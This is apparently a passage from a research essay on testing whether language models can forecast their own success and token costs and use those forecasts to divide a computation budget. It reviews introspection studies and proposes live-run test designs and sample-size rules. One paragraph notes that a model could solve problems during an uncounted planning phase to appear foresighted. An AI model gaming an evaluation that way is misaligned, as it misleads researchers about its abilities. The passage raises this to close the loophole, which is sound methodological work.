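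Tests should include unfamiliar subjects. A model can learn that competition problems take thousands of tokens and school arithmetic takes hundreds, but that won't help it with a new kind of task. The accuracy forecasters that Yax and colleagues trained, for example, missed many confident mistakes on distant topics. Testing new budgets is just as important, since a model trained on one budget may have learned a fixed way of dividing it.

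### Comparing the model with an outside observer

Comparing how well two models predict the behaviour of one of them tests whether that model has privileged access to information about itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the next number they wrote in a sequence would be even. They fine-tuned one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first, then tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new sets of prompts. If the models relied only on this training, the first should have no consistent advantage.

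Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o's behaviour was also predicted more accurately by GPT-4o itself (49.4 percent) than by Llama (36.6 percent). More training examples did not close the gap.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without retraining its self-predictions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. A planner would need to adjust its self-predictions in this way, because a memorised record of its abilities goes out of date whenever its developer updates the model.

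The advantage didn't extend to the forecasts that matter for a budget. When Binder and colleagues asked models to predict how long their response would be or whether their answer would be correct, most did no better than always guessing the most common result. They suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating the start of its answer. That might work for a single word, but it would be little help in predicting the length or correctness of a solution thousands of tokens long.

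Later studies found less evidence of privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that Binder and colleagues' models needed fine-tuning to show strong signs of it. It also controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are, because one model may predict another badly simply because it processes language very differently. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how their own answers would change if the prompt changed. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did.

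The comparison is most sensitive on problems where the two models get different results. Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage on such problems for factual questions. They trained their classifiers on all the questions and narrowed to the disagreements only for testing. A classifier trained on the disagreements alone could have learned to predict one model's success from signs of the other's failure.

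Researchers could extend this idea to whole plans. Two models of similar ability would each plan how to divide a computation budget across the same set of problems, including some that take one model much more computation than the other. Each model would then work under its own plan and under the other's, with both plans scaled to the same total budget. If both models did better with their own plans, those plans would contain information specific to the model that made them.

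Equally good forecasts from the second model would weaken the claim that the first model monitors itself in particular, but the first model could still use its own forecasts to guide its choices and improve its results.

### Running the test live

To show that monitoring and control combine, a test has to make the model do the work after it plans and detect whether its forecasts change that work. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta replay old runs in TRIAGE, so they can't show whether a model would follow its plan or shorten its work to fit the budget. BAGEN also uses replays, so a forecast can't change the run.

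The budget should also cover the tokens used for planning, including hidden reasoning. In the four-problem example, even a perfect planner that uses 1,000 tokens on its plan has 9,000 left, so it can solve at most three problems. Splitting the budget equally takes almost no planning, which leaves nearly all the tokens for the problems. If planning tokens didn't count, a model could solve most of the problems while planning, list the ones it had solved, and appear to have excellent foresight.

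Some live runs should hold the model to its first plan, to test how well it judges the problems in advance. Others should let it revise the plan as it works, to show how much it gains from noticing that a problem is taking longer than expected. The software should not reveal which answers are correct in either kind of run, since that would do part of the monitoring for the model.

One run per set of problems is not enough. If the score difference between two plans has a standard deviation of *s* problems per set, and the true average difference is *d*, the number of sets needed is roughly

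$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If *s* is 1.5 and *d* is half a problem, the test needs about 71 sets. A difference of a quarter of a problem would need about 280. Repeating runs on the same set reduces the noise but can't replace testing on more sets, because a plan might suit one group of problems by accident.

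Researchers should also decide what counts as success before they see the results. Cacioli sorted 20 models into behavioural types using fixed cut-offs and one run per question. Moving the cut-offs by five percentage points changed the type of nine or ten of them.

### Results for and against the combined ability

The following results would count for or against each condition. A model has to meet all four on the same problems, since it might predict well in science but keep to its allocations only in mathematics.

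| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Forecasts of success and cost distinguish between problems of the same kind, including in new subjects | Forecasts are no better than the average for that kind of problem |
| Control | Token use follows the amounts that researchers assign and stays within them | The model often overruns, or writes the same amount whatever the assignment |
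| Dependence | Changing the forecasts changes the plan in the way the budget requires, while ability stays the same | The forecasts change but the plan doesn't |
| Improvement | The model's own plan beats the equal split and the shuffle in live runs, after paying for planning | The advantage is absent, or disappears once planning tokens count |

A plan that stays the same when the forecast changes is evidence against dependence only if the change was large enough to matter. If a model already intends to skip a problem because it expects to need 8,000 tokens, raising that forecast to 10,000 should make no difference. If a model has learned that its forecasts are unreliable, it might do better by splitting the budget equally. That would be a sensible policy, but it would not meet the third condition.

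A high total score can't replace these tests, because a strong model may solve most problems however it divides its tokens. Suppose one model solves 25 of 30 problems with its own plan and 25 with a shuffled one, while a weaker model solves 12 with its own plan and 6 with a shuffled one. The first model is more useful, but only the second model's results show a gain from deciding which problems get its tokens. Researchers would still have to change the second model's forecasts to learn whether those forecasts caused the gain.
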